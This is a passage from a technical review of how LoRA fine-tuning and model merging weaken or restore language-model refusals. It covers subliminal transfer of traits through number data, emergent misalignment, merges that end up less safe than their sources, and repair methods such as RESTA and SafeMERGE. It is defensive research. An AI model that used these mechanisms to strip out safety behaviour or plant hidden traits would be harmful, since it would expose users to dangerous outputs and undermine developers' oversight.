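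In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, a reply from Carnegie Mellon University, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute the conclusion even for open models. They reproduced the rise and fall with rank when they used one learning rate for all ranks. But they set $\alpha$ equal to the rank, which keeps the scaling factor $\alpha/r$ at 1, and lower ranks then need a higher learning rate. When they tuned the learning rate for each rank, the effect was strongest at the lowest ranks and fell steadily as the rank increased.

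The amount of data also mattered. With 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 sequences, the effect was strong at every rank tested and with full fine-tuning. Repeating 10,000 sequences for 40 passes did not adequately replace more unique data. LoRA therefore isn't necessary for subliminal learning, but it can greatly reduce the data required.

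Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that produced the strongest preference, as long as the student still wrote coherent text. Their results show how strong the effect can become at each rank, but a developer who tunes the learning rate for task performance might see a weaker effect.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) also found the effect at high ranks, in a Qwen3 model that handles both images and text. It used 100,000 number sequences and trained students on six traits. On average, training multiplied the probability of the answer that matched the trait by about 48 at rank 8 and about 31 at rank 256. Fully fine-tuned students trained on a preference for cats still showed some of that preference.

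Feng and colleagues suggest that limiting an update favours simple changes, and that a general liking for cats may be a simpler way to fit the teacher's numbers than memorizing thousands of sequences. Drake and Eberstadt similarly explain emergent misalignment by suggesting that a small adapter may fit narrow data by making a broad change to the model. The idea is still tentative, and Feng and colleagues expect that more complex traits may need a higher rank.

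### Protecting safety during fine-tuning

The simplest precaution is to mix examples of refusals into the training data. Qi and colleagues tried this when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset. Adding 250 safety examples lowered the harmful-response rate from 31.8 to 21.8 per cent, and adding 500 lowered it to 19.7. With 1,000 the rate was 22.1 per cent, so more examples did not clearly help, and all three rates were far above the model's original 5.5 per cent. The team did not fully examine whether the added refusals made the model less useful, so a developer who tries this should also measure how often the model complies with harmless requests.

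Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, change the adapter instead of the data. Their method projects the updates in selected layers onto a "safety-aligned subspace", a set of directions associated with safe behaviour. In general, if the columns of a matrix $U$ have length 1, are at right angles to each other and span the chosen directions, the projected update is

$$UU^\top BA.$$

This keeps the part of the update that lies in those directions and removes the rest. For example, if an adapter adds $(3,4)$ to a layer's output and the subspace contains only the first direction, the projected adapter adds $(3,0)$. The adapter stays small because $UU^\top B$ has the same shape as $B$.

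The directions are hard to choose. One option is to compare a safety-trained model with its pretrained version, but their difference also contains everything else the model learned after pretraining. And if the 4 in the example was what made the adapter good at its task, the projection removes that ability along with any harm. Hsu and colleagues report that Safe LoRA kept models about as safe as the original even after training on purely malicious data. When the data mixed harmless and malicious examples, it reduced the damage from the malicious ones and preserved performance on the intended task. These results come from the method's own developers and date from 2024, before the work on emergent misalignment, so they don't show whether Safe LoRA prevents that problem too.

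Other methods target emergent misalignment directly. In inoculation prompting, which Drake and Eberstadt credit to Tan and colleagues (2025), developers add an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then leave it out when people use the model. This resembles Betley and colleagues' comparison in which the user had asked for insecure code. If the prompt already explains the flaw, training puts less pressure on the model to become generally malicious. In Drake and Eberstadt's test, the method reduced misaligned answers from 4.75 per cent to zero. However, developers have to know what is wrong with the data to write the instruction, and in that case it may be better to fix the data.

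Developers can also stop training from using a particular direction in the model's activations. Drake and Eberstadt cite Casademunt and colleagues (2025), who used this method to reduce emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in one model and sixfold in another. But when Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the misaligned direction while training it on bad medical advice, the share of misaligned answers rose from about 24 to about 50 per cent. The increase appeared in all three repetitions, and steering along random directions did not cause it.

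A more general precaution is to penalize the fine-tuned model for moving too far from the original. Feng and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues (2026) in which a penalty on changes to the model's output probabilities confined misalignment to the training subject. In their own experiments, however, penalties strengthened subliminal learning. With 10,000 number sequences, a rank-256 adapter barely picked up the teacher's preference, but adding a well-tuned penalty on its weights made it pick up the preference at least about as strongly as a rank-8 adapter without a penalty. A stronger penalty on output probabilities had a similar effect when the students learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A setting that limits one kind of unwanted change can therefore increase another, so developers need to test for both.

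## What happens to safety behaviour when models are merged?

Merging can preserve a model's refusals, weaken them, or preserve them while destroying a subtler safety skill. The outcome depends partly on which source models have had safety training. Simple arithmetic gives the share of that training left in the merged weights, but that share often doesn't predict whether the merged model will still refuse.

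### How much of the safety update remains

Let $\theta_0$ be a pretrained network and $s$ the change that safety training makes to its weights. Suppose one developer fine-tunes the safety-trained model for medicine, which adds a change $a$, and another fine-tunes the pretrained network for mathematics, which adds a change $b$. The average of their models is

$$\tfrac12\big[(\theta_0+s+a)+(\theta_0+b)\big]=\theta_0+\tfrac12s+\tfrac12(a+b),$$

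so only half of the safety update is left. If both developers start from the safety-trained model, the average is

$$\tfrac12\big[(\theta_0+s+a)+(\theta_0+s+b)\big]=\theta_0+s+\tfrac12(a+b),$$

and $s$ survives whole. More generally, if $m$ of $n$ source models contain $s$, a plain average contains $m/n$ of it.

With task arithmetic, the result also depends on which model the user chooses as the base. Suppose both source models contain $s$. If the user subtracts the pretrained weights, each task vector includes $s$, and adding the two at a scale of 0.8 gives $1.6s$, more than either model had. If the user subtracts the safety-trained weights instead, the task vectors don't contain $s$, and the merge keeps exactly $s$ at any scale.

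These sums hold only if later fine-tuning leaves $s$ unchanged. But fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, so $a$ or $b$ may partly reverse the safety update. If $b$ includes $-0.4s$, for instance, the second average contains only $0.8s$.

### Why refusals don't shrink in proportion

When averaging halves the safety update, the merged model could keep nearly all of the refusals or almost none. As a simplified example, suppose a model refuses whenever some internal signal exceeds 1, and that this signal is proportional to the safety update. If safety training raised the signal for a harmful request to 3, halving the update lowers it to 1.5 and the model still refuses. If safety training raised it only to 1.5, halving the update lowers it to 0.75 and the model answers.

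Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, found a drop of this kind in four open chat models. They added random changes of increasing size to the weights and measured the harmful-response rate. The rate stayed low in a region around the original weights, which they call a "safety basin", and jumped abruptly outside it, whereas general ability declined gradually. The models still wrote fluent text where the rate was high, so gibberish does not explain the jump. However, the main tests used only 80 requests and counted refusals by searching for keywords.

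Random weight changes also represent task vectors poorly. According to *AsFT* (2025), the safe region is wide along the line between a model's unaligned and aligned weights but narrow along directions associated with harmful training. Two merges that move the weights equally far can therefore differ in safety.

Adding more safety-trained weights does not always help either. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) describes experiments that copied weight matrices from safety-trained models into their unaligned counterparts. Copying the feed-forward matrices transferred most of the refusal behaviour, but copying additional blocks sometimes made the model refuse less.

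This casts doubt on the argument in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) that a mix of a pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version must be at least as safe as the pretrained one. The paper's tests on Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B are consistent with the argument. As the share of pretrained weights grew, scores on a toxicity test fell towards the pretrained level, and scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed. But results from two models cannot show that every such mix is at least as safe as the pretrained model, and averaging weights does not mathematically guarantee it.

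### Does one unsafe model spoil a merge?

The best-known paper on this question is *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024). The researchers tested several popular merging methods and found that they pass on misalignment as well as expertise. As the subtitle suggests, the finding is about merging a misaligned model with aligned ones, and *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it the same way.

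Later work sometimes cites the paper for a broader claim. *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026), for example, cites it as showing that merging specialist models into a safety-trained model makes that model less safe, without limiting this to unsafe specialists. The difference matters to developers because testing each source model and leaving out those that fail avoids the danger if it comes only from unsafe models, but not if safe models can also produce an unsafe merge.

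As a remedy, Hammoud and colleagues propose generating synthetic examples for safety and for each area of expertise, then including both in merging methods that already optimize their settings on data. Optimizing on mathematics problems alone does not penalize settings that lose refusals. Adding harmful requests with safe answers lowers those settings' scores. This approach treats safety as one more skill to preserve. But someone has to generate the data and repeat the optimization for every new merge. A merge optimized on synthetic requests may also do less well on other kinds of requests.

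In *LED-Merging*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how far a merged model can move from its sources. They merged chat models with mathematics and code models that shared the same pretrained base, the case where the average keeps only part of $s$. The table gives harmful-response rates in per cent on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, with the source models' rates in brackets.

| Source models | Model Stock | Task arithmetic | Model Breadcrumbs | TIES |
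|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 chat (21.5) and mathematics (42.0) | 36.0 | 26.5 | 33.0 | 35.75 |
| Llama 3 chat (21.5) and code (61.25) | 17.25 | 38.0 | 39.5 | 45.0 |
| All three Llama 3 models | 23.25 | 32.0 | 38.25 | 41.25 |
| Mistral chat (54.75) and mathematics (46.0) | no score | 55.75 | 63.75 | 62.0 |

With Llama 3, all but one of the merged models fell between their safest and least safe sources, so merging made the chat model less safe and the specialists safer. The exception scored 17.25 per cent against the chat model's 21.5 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance.

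With Mistral, all three merges that could be scored did worse than both of their sources. The task arithmetic merge was only one point worse than the chat model, but the TIES and Breadcrumbs merges were 7 to 9 points worse, and they also did worse than both sources on a second safety test. So a merge can be less safe than any of its sources. These results don't show that merging safe models can produce an unsafe one, because both Mistral sources already answered about half of the harmful requests.

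Merging also reduced ability, which complicates the comparison. The Llama 3 chat and mathematics models each solved about 80 per cent of GSM8K problems, but their merges solved at most 60 per cent, and the task-arithmetic merge of all three models solved 13 per cent. A model that has lost this much ability may give a harmless answer because it can no longer give a useful one.

### Refusal can survive while judgement fails

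Safety can require a model to judge how dangerous a request is, as well as to refuse. For example, a model that screens medical questions might need to distinguish a mildly risky request from a very dangerous one. Choudhary and colleagues tested whether a merged model could keep both skills.

They fully fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small Google chat model. One copy learned to sort medical prompts into four levels of harm, using about 9,000 examples from a dataset called CARES. The other learned to refuse harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals, using about 262,000 examples from WildJailbreak. They then merged the two copies, giving each equal weight. All figures below are percentages.

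| Model | Harm level correct | Adversarial requests refused | Benign compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma before fine-tuning | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Classification model | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusal model | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Linear merge | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| SLERP merge | 12.9 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| TIES merge | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| DARE and TIES merge | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

A linear merge with equal weights contains half of each task vector, but it kept about 88 per cent of the improvement in refusal and only 16 per cent of the improvement in classification. Every merge had a classification accuracy well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four levels. Such low scores suggest that the merged models often refused or replied in ordinary prose instead of giving a level, so they may have kept some ability to recognize harm that the score did not measure.

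Answer format probably also explains the classification model's odd results. The model had learned to reply with a harm level, which doesn't count as a refusal, so it appears to comply with every harmless request and nearly every harmful one.

The team looked for the cause in the weights. The two task vectors were almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.011, so they did not point in opposite directions. But the refusal vector was 4 to 5 times as long as the other in each layer. TIES favours large changes when it trims entries and elects signs, and it chose the refusal model's sign in 73.5 per cent of the sign conflicts.

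This explanation fits TIES better than it fits the linear merge, which halves both vectors instead of selecting the larger one. In a linear merge, the difference in length can matter only through how the network responds. Half of a large refusal update may still trigger refusals, and it may also disturb the smaller changes that classification depends on.

To separate the effect of vector length from that of training data size, the team retrained the refusal model on 9,000 examples and repeated the merges. The new refusal model had far fewer large weight changes and refused 77.0 per cent of the adversarial requests. Classification still scored only 10.5 per cent with linear averaging and SLERP, and 0.4 per cent with TIES, which suggests that the imbalance was not the whole explanation.

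Only the merge with DARE and TIES changed direction. Its classification score rose to 20.0 per cent and its refusal rate fell to 29.2 per cent. Choudhary and colleagues take this reversal as support for their explanation, but the merge lost most of both skills, since its classification score is still below chance and its refusal rate is almost exactly what it was before fine-tuning. The retrained refusal model was also weaker before merging. A better test would rescale the original task vectors to the same length before merging, which the team leaves to future work.

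The study tested only one small model and one pair of skills, merged with equal weights. Different weights might have preserved more of the classification skill. Still, the study shows that a high refusal rate can hide the loss of another safety skill. Checking which attention heads (separate units within the attention layers) survived would not have revealed the loss either, because each merge kept 49 to 65 per cent of the heads that the classification model needed, even though the skill had almost disappeared.

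### Merges that kept their refusals

Several experiments have had better results, and one allows a rough test of the arithmetic. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) merged Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter chat model with a medical model trained from the same pretrained base. The models were merged either by adding both task vectors to the base in full or by using SLERP, which is close to a weighted average for models this similar. The safety scores appear to come from the same set of 659 harmful prompts.

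| Model | Share of chat update | Share of medical update | Safe answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical model | 0 | 1 | 29.7 |
| SLERP, favouring the medical model | 0.3 | 0.7 | 79.4 |
| SLERP, favouring the chat model | 0.7 | 0.3 | 88.5 |
| Both updates in full | 1 | 1 | 98.3 |
| Chat model | 1 | 0 | 98.8 |

Keeping more of the chat update made the merged model safer, but the gain was not proportional. Keeping 30 per cent of the update closed 72 per cent of the safety gap between the medical model and the chat model. When both updates were included in full, the merged model was about as safe as the chat model and nearly matched the medical model on medical tests, scoring 61.3 per cent to the medical model's 61.4.

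A similar merge with a finance model was equally safe when both updates were added in full. The same recipe made a Qwen2.5 code model safer with little loss of coding ability, but it made a Qwen2.5 mathematics model less safe and worse at mathematics, so keeping $s$ whole does not guarantee a safer model. The paper gives two different safety scores, 82.8 and 92.4, for one of the finance SLERP merges, so the SLERP figures need some caution.

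The base model's safety training also matters. Ma, Shi and colleagues built 120 models from three safety-trained bases. They used four merging methods and five scales to add either a mathematics adapter or the task vector of a public "uncensored" model, which no longer refused requests. Each merge added one task vector to its base, so the safety update was intact before the merge.

Before merging, Qwen2.5-7B answered 20 per cent of 400 harmful requests, Llama 3.1 8B answered 17 per cent and Mistral 7B answered 48 per cent. Adding the mathematics adapter did not raise the rate for Qwen or Llama at any scale. The rate fell to as low as 9 per cent for Qwen and 7 per cent for Llama, but Ma, Shi and colleagues attribute most of this fall to the way their judges scored requests for copyrighted text. Adding the uncensored model raised the rate to as much as 61 per cent for Qwen and 54 per cent for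 Llama. On Mistral, adding either one raised the rate, to between 51 and 65 per cent. The four merging methods gave rates within 3.5 points of each other, so the choice of base and source model mattered far more than the method.

The merging formula made a larger difference in *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler, 2026), which merged five adapters for Qwen 3.5. Only one was trained for safety, so simple averaging reduced that adapter to one fifth of its strength. In the 4-billion-parameter model, merges made by simple averaging refused at most 25.5 per cent of harmful requests, while task arithmetic reached 50 per cent and TIES 68.5 per cent. When only one adapter makes a particular change, TIES preserves much more of it than simple averaging does.

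Training time also affected the results. TIES did best with adapters trained for three times as long as was best for their own tasks, while simple averaging fell to 6 per cent with adapters trained for five times as long. The paper does not report how often the safety adapter refused by itself, so readers cannot calculate what share of its refusals survived merging. The team tested refusal only on harmful requests, and the TIES merges may also have refused more harmless ones.

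Selecting a merge by its test scores may compromise safety. Kozodoi and colleagues used a method called greedy soup, which kept an adapter only if it improved accuracy on ordinary tasks. The resulting 4-billion-parameter merges refused at most 23 per cent of harmful requests. The researchers suggest that the selection may have left out the safety adapter altogether.

### Testing the merged model

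Safety tests of the source models do not show that the merged model is safe, because its weights are different. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports that researchers have built models that pass safety tests individually but become unsafe when merged. Testing the sources is still worthwhile, because an unsafe source is a known risk.

The developer therefore has to test the merged model itself, and test it again after changing a weight, a scale or the base model. Running the source models on the same requests, with the same chat template and judge, helps to show where a change came from. The test also needs enough requests. If a model answers 20 per cent of 400 requests, the standard error is 2 points, but with 50 requests it is almost 6, which is too large to detect a moderate loss.

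Refusal tests should include more than a fixed list of plain requests. Ma, Shi and colleagues found that the Qwen and Llama mathematics merges looked similarly safe on such a list. With requests adapted to each model, the Qwen merges answered 28 to 38 per cent and the Llama merges at most 12 per cent. The unmerged Qwen model's rate also doubled, from 24 to 48 per cent, so the merges probably inherited this weakness from their base.

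Compliance with harmless requests needs its own test, because a merged model can inherit excessive caution. *AlignMerge* (2025) gives the example of a safety-trained source model that refuses to discuss protest or security training at all. In the Gemma study, the merged model that refused adversarial requests most often also refused 27 per cent of harmless ones, compared with 7 per cent for the original chat model.

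The third kind of test depends on what the model is for. A content-moderation model has to grade harm, and a medical model has to give accurate facts and indicate when it is uncertain. Song and Zheng describe preserving such qualities in merged medical models as an open problem. The Gemma merges could not have done the classification job that one of their source models was trained for, but a developer who measured only refusals would have judged them a success because they refused over 80 per cent of adversarial requests.

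## Can merging restore safety that fine-tuning has weakened?

Merging can bring a fine-tuned model's harmful-response rate back to about its original level, sometimes with little loss of what the model learned. It is less clear whether all of the original behaviour returns, because most tests measure only whether the model refuses plain harmful requests.

### Averaging with the original model

The simplest repair is to average the fine-tuned model with the safety-trained model it came from. If $\theta_s$ holds the safety-trained weights and $\tau$ is the task vector from fine-tuning, then

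$$(1-\lambda)\,\theta_s+\lambda\,(\theta_s+\tau)=\theta_s+\lambda\tau.$$

Merging the fine-tuned model with the safety-trained one keeps the safety-trained weights in full and shrinks the task vector, multiplying it by a factor $\lambda$ below 1. With a LoRA adapter, this only requires multiplying the adapter's scaling factor by $\lambda$, so a user can try several strengths without making a new checkpoint.

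Averaging shrinks the useful and harmful parts of $\tau$ equally, so it helps only if refusals recover faster than the new skill fades. This can happen because refusals often change abruptly. The simplified model from the previous section refuses whenever an internal signal exceeds 1. If fine-tuning lowered the signal for some request from 1.5 to 0.9, halving $\tau$ raises it to 1.2 and the model refuses again.

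In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers who have no good safety data average the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. The original safety training data are rarely public, and they argue that substitutes are usually worse, but the released weights already contain the result of that training. They report that averaging reduced the loss of safety and improved task performance across several tasks and models.

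In 2023, Lin and colleagues used averaging for the opposite purpose, to recover abilities that a model had lost in preference training, which teaches a model to give the answers people prefer. They averaged the trained model with its earlier version, which also undid part of the preference training. What averaging restores depends on which of the two models had the missing behaviour.

### Adding back a safety vector

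RESTA, which Bhardwaj and colleagues introduced in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (2024), leaves the task vector at full strength and adds a separate safety vector. This vector is the difference between the safety-trained model $\theta_s$ and a copy $\theta_h$ that no longer refuses. The repaired model is

$$\theta_s+\tau+\lambda(\theta_s-\theta_h).$$

This is the same as subtracting the task vector of the harmful copy, much as Ilharco and colleagues subtracted a vector for toxic text. If the harmful copy is a LoRA adapter, the user has to reverse the sign of $A$ or $B$ but not both.

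The developers tested RESTA on versions of Llama 2 fine-tuned for several subjects, using a set of harmful questions called CATQA. RESTA reduced the average share of unsafe answers from 33.57 to 12.17 per cent in models with parameter-efficient fine-tuning, and from 22.16 to 4.34 per cent in fully fine-tuned models. They report little or no loss of performance on the intended tasks. Preserving that performance depends on the harmful copy having learned nothing useful, since the subtraction removes everything in its task vector.

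### SafeMERGE: repairing selected layers

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, change only the parts of an adapter that seem to have moved away from safe behaviour. The method needs a second adapter, trained on harmful requests with safe answers. It then treats each adapted weight matrix as follows:

1. Subtract the pretrained matrix from the safety-trained one. The difference, $V$, stands for the change that made the model safe.
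2. Multiply the fine-tuning update $\Delta W$ by $VV^\top$, which keeps mainly the parts that lie in the output directions of $V$.
3. Compute the cosine between $\Delta W$ and the result, treating each matrix as one long list of numbers.
4. If the cosine is below a threshold, usually about 0.7, replace the update with $w\,\Delta W+(1-w)\,\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$, where $\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$ comes from the safety adapter. Otherwise, leave it alone.

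Suppose safety training changed only the first of a layer's two outputs, and the adapter adds $(3,4)$. Step 2 gives a multiple of $(3,0)$, and the cosine between this and $(3,4)$ is $3/5=0.6$, so the method merges this matrix. Safe LoRA uses the same test but then projects the update instead of blending in a safety adapter.

The formula cannot detect updates that oppose the safety direction, although Djuhera and colleagues describe the test as finding both these and updates at right angles to it. Reversing the sign of $\Delta W$ also reverses the sign of $VV^\top\Delta W$, so the cosine stays the same. In the example, an adapter that adds $(-5,0)$ directly opposes the safety change, yet its cosine is 1 and the method leaves it unchanged. The test detects changes in directions that safety training did not use. Such changes may often accompany a loss of safety, but the geometry does not explain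 why they would cause it.

### A comparison of the repairs

Djuhera and colleagues also tested rival methods, including averaging and RESTA, so their results provide an independent check on both. They trained rank-8 adapters for two Llama and two Qwen chat models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. They measured harmful-response rates on two public sets of requests, DirectHarm and HEx-PHI, using a classifier to judge the responses. A second classifier gave similar results.

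The table averages their figures over the eight combinations of model and task. All values are percentages.

| Model | Task score | DirectHarm | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 60.7 | 12.2 | 8.7 |
| Fine-tuned, no repair | 70.3 | 23.2 | 14.3 |
| RESTA | 62.4 | 13.4 | 10.6 |
| Averaging with the original | 67.0 | 14.1 | 10.9 |
| Safe LoRA | 71.0 | 16.4 | 10.8 |
| Safety examples mixed into training | 70.3 | 12.0 | 8.2 |
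| SafeMERGE | 71.0 | 8.9 | 6.9 |

The new tests support the claim that averaging reduces harmful responses. Averaging removed between 56 and 100 per cent of the rise in harmful responses on DirectHarm, and Qwen-2's rate ended slightly below that of the original chat model. Averaging also kept between 50 and 93 per cent of the improvement on the intended task. The averaged models always did better on that task than the original chat model but never as well as the fine-tuned one, so whether averaging "improves" performance depends on which of the two is used for comparison.

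This check is less certain because the averaging formula that Djuhera and colleagues print adds half of the original weights to all of the fine-tuned weights. Used as printed, it would make the weights about 1.5 times as large and probably break the model. The scores look like those of a proper average, so the error may be only in the printed formula. Djuhera and colleagues also note that this repair assumes the original chat model is safe, which is not true of every model. For example, one Mistral chat model answered about half of the harmful requests in earlier tests, so averaging with it could not restore refusals to those requests.

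RESTA did worse than its developers had reported. It restored most of the lost safety on the Llama models but kept only about a sixth of the task improvement on average across all four models. Llama 2's accuracy on PubMedQA fell from 72.6 to 57.1 per cent, close to the original model's 55.2. On Qwen-2 fine-tuned on mathematics, RESTA lowered the HEx-PHI rate only from 16.8 to 15.8 per cent. The original harmful dataset was unavailable, so Djuhera's team trained the harmful copies on other data. That may explain some of the difference, but it also shows that the method is sensitive to how the harmful copy is made.

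SafeMERGE had the lowest DirectHarm rate in all six tests on Llama 3.1 and the Qwen models. On Llama 2, it tied with RESTA in mathematics and had a higher DirectHarm rate than RESTA on PubMedQA, but its PubMedQA accuracy was far better. It changed 28 or 29 of the 64 adapted matrices in the Llama models and 34 of 56 in the Qwen models.

### How much SafeMERGE depends on its settings

Raising SafeMERGE's threshold merges more matrices, which makes the model safer but worse at its task. At a threshold of 1, the method becomes an ordinary merge of the two adapters. The best thresholds were between 0.65 and 0.75, with the safety adapter supplying 10 to 40 per cent of each merged update. Merging as few as eight matrices substantially reduced harmful responses.

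The merging formula also mattered. DARE gave about the same results as a weighted average, but TIES often brought the task score back to roughly its level before fine-tuning. On mathematics, Qwen-2.5 scored 54.6 per cent before fine-tuning, 78.4 after merging with a weighted average, and 56.7 after merging with TIES.

Djuhera and colleagues chose these settings on the same requests they used for the final scores, because the safety benchmarks have no separate validation set. This makes the results somewhat optimistic. In a check on one model, they chose the threshold on a fifth of the data and found similar results on the rest. Three other tasks, all about telecommunications, provide better evidence because the researchers reused the earlier thresholds. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on one of these datasets raised its DirectHarm rate from 5.0 to 36.7 per cent. SafeMERGE lowered it to 6.9 per cent,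 while the task score fell only from 38.7 to 38.5.

The choice of safety adapter is equally important. Djuhera and colleagues trained several on 100 to 2,500 public examples and kept the safest for each model. With the adapter trained on 100 examples, Qwen-2 still gave harmful responses to 15.5 per cent of DirectHarm requests. The rate was 6.8 per cent with 500 examples and 9.2 per cent with 2,500, so more data did not always help. A developer who doesn't compare adapters may restore much less safety.

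The experiments also leave it unclear whether SafeMERGE preserves Llama 2's general ability. Before any fine-tuning, the Llama 2 chat model scored 23.6 per cent on MMLU, which is worse than guessing. Arcee's test of the same model gave 46.4 per cent. Something was probably wrong with the prompts or the scoring, so these MMLU scores could not have revealed a loss of knowledge in Llama 2. The other three models scored well above chance, and their scores hardly changed after SafeMERGE.

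### Merging compared with more safety training

Mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data came closest to SafeMERGE. With 2,500 examples, it brought the average DirectHarm rate back to the original level without lowering the average task score. It also beat averaging with the original model on both safety and ability. This is evidence against Farn and colleagues' argument that substitute safety data are too poor to be useful, at least as measured by refusal. Poorer data might still teach a model to refuse too much, which the comparison did not measure.

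Results for mixed training varied widely. On Llama 2, it lowered the DirectHarm rate after mathematics training from 27.8 to 7.5 per cent, the same rate as SafeMERGE, but after PubMedQA training only from 12.5 to 12.2 per cent. Safety examples made up at most 1.2 per cent of the PubMedQA training data, which may have been too few to have much effect. However, the same mixture halved the rate on Llama 3.1.

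Another result suggests that some of this variation is noise. With 100 safety examples in the PubMedQA data, Llama 2's DirectHarm rate was 26.0 per cent, twice the rate with none. Adding 100 refusals is unlikely to have caused that increase. Results may vary between training runs by more than the gaps between several of the methods in the table, so repeated runs would be needed to rank them reliably.

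The comparison also leaves out the obvious alternative of training the finished model a little further on safety examples. SafeMERGE already requires safety data and a training run, so it saves work only when a developer reuses the safety adapter for other tasks built on the same base model. Merging is also useful when someone has the fine-tuned weights but not the training data, or no longer controls the training process.

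### Protecting safety while merging several models

Averaging, RESTA and SafeMERGE repair one fine-tuned model, while other methods try to prevent damage when several models are combined. LED-Merging (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) first locates the weights that matter most to each source model, including the safety-trained one. It then separates conflicting updates, so that a mathematics update does not overwrite a weight that refusals depend on. This resembles TIES, but it selects weights by their estimated importance instead of the size of their change. However, some weights may matter for both mathematics and refusal, in which case separating the updates cannot preserve both abilities.

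AlignMerge, described by Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025) in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, starts from an instruction-tuned model and looks for a change $\delta$ to its weights that minimizes the sum of three penalties:

$$\sum_k\lambda_k\lVert\delta-\tau_k\rVert_G^2+\lambda_{\text{align}}\lVert P\delta\rVert_F^2+\lambda_{\text{bud}}\max(0,\,a_{\min}-a(\delta))^2.$$

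The first penalty keeps the merge close to the task vectors $\tau_k$ of the specialist models. The second discourages changes in directions that strongly affect safe behaviour, and the projection $P$ selects those directions. The third applies only when an alignment score $a$ falls below a chosen minimum. $G$ and $F$ are Fisher matrices, so the penalty for a change is larger where the model's predictions are more sensitive to it.

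Suppose there is one specialist with the task vector $(1,1)$, and only the first direction affects safety. Leave out the third penalty, let the first cost 1 per squared unit in either direction, and let the second cost 9 in the first direction. The method then minimizes

$$(\delta_1-1)^2+(\delta_2-1)^2+9\delta_1^2,$$

which gives $\delta=(0.1,\,1)$. The merge keeps a tenth of the specialist's change where it threatens safety and all of it elsewhere.

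Roy and colleagues call alignment an "explicit invariant" of the merge, but the formula only penalises a loss of alignment, so a large enough reduction in the first penalty can outweigh it. The alignment score measures how cleanly the model's internal activations separate safe from unsafe prompts. The score is stable because it does not depend on sampled answers, but a model could separate the prompts well and still answer the unsafe ones.

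Roy and colleagues report that, across five model families, AlignMerge gets better alignment scores and produces less toxic text than SafeMERGE and several general merging methods. The alignment score is weak evidence for AlignMerge because the method optimizes it directly. Toxicity and ratings from a language-model judge are better tests.

Independent support for these methods is uneven. Djuhera and colleagues' results support the safety benefit of averaging and partly support that of RESTA. Roy and colleagues tested SafeMERGE, but as a competitor to their own method. Neither group included LED-Merging in its comparisons. AlignMerge's results come from its developers.

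### When merged models write worse text

Averaging is a form of interpolation, so the merged model lies on the straight line between a first model at $t=0$ and a second at $t=1$. Extrapolation continues along the line past one of them. *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2024) starts from the observation that interpolated models usually perform between their sources. So if preference training improved a model, going further in the same direction might improve it more.

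In the published version, Zheng (2025) reports that this worked on open models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters. One experiment used direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. A model trained for a fifth of the usual steps and then extrapolated beat the fully trained one.

A simple approximation shows why this can work and why it has a limit. If the loss along the line is roughly

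$$L(t)=L(0)-pt+\tfrac12qt^2,$$

it is lowest at $t=p/q$. With $p=0.3$ and $q=0.2$, that is 1.5, so going half as far again as training did is an improvement. At $t=3$ the whole gain has gone. A model whose training stopped early has more room to gain than one that is already near the lowest point.

*Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation* (2024) found such a limit with LoRA models trained for different writing styles. The style kept changing smoothly for some distance beyond the trained models, but results became unstable at around $t=-1$ and $t=2$.

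Merging can also cause localized text degeneration, such as text that repeats itself or stops making sense, even when overall performance seems to improve. Qing, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) found this in *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge*. They tested interpolation and extrapolation on sixteen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using task arithmetic, TIES, and DARE with TIES to bring the models closer to human preferences.

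An average score can easily hide this. Suppose a judge gives each of a model's 100 answers 7 points out of 10. After a merge, 97 answers get 7.5 points, and the other three collapse into repetition and get 1. The average rises to 7.3 even though three of the answers are now unusable.

These results are consistent with Zheng's, since a model can improve on benchmarks and still fail occasionally. They do not directly test the repair of safety after fine-tuning, but averaging with the original model is interpolation, and RESTA resembles extrapolation because it pushes the fine-tuned model away from a harmful one. Tests with short answers, such as GSM8K and PubMedQA, could miss these failures, so a developer should also read long answers from the repaired model and check whether it repeats itself more often than the original.

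### Does refusal mean that the original behaviour is back?

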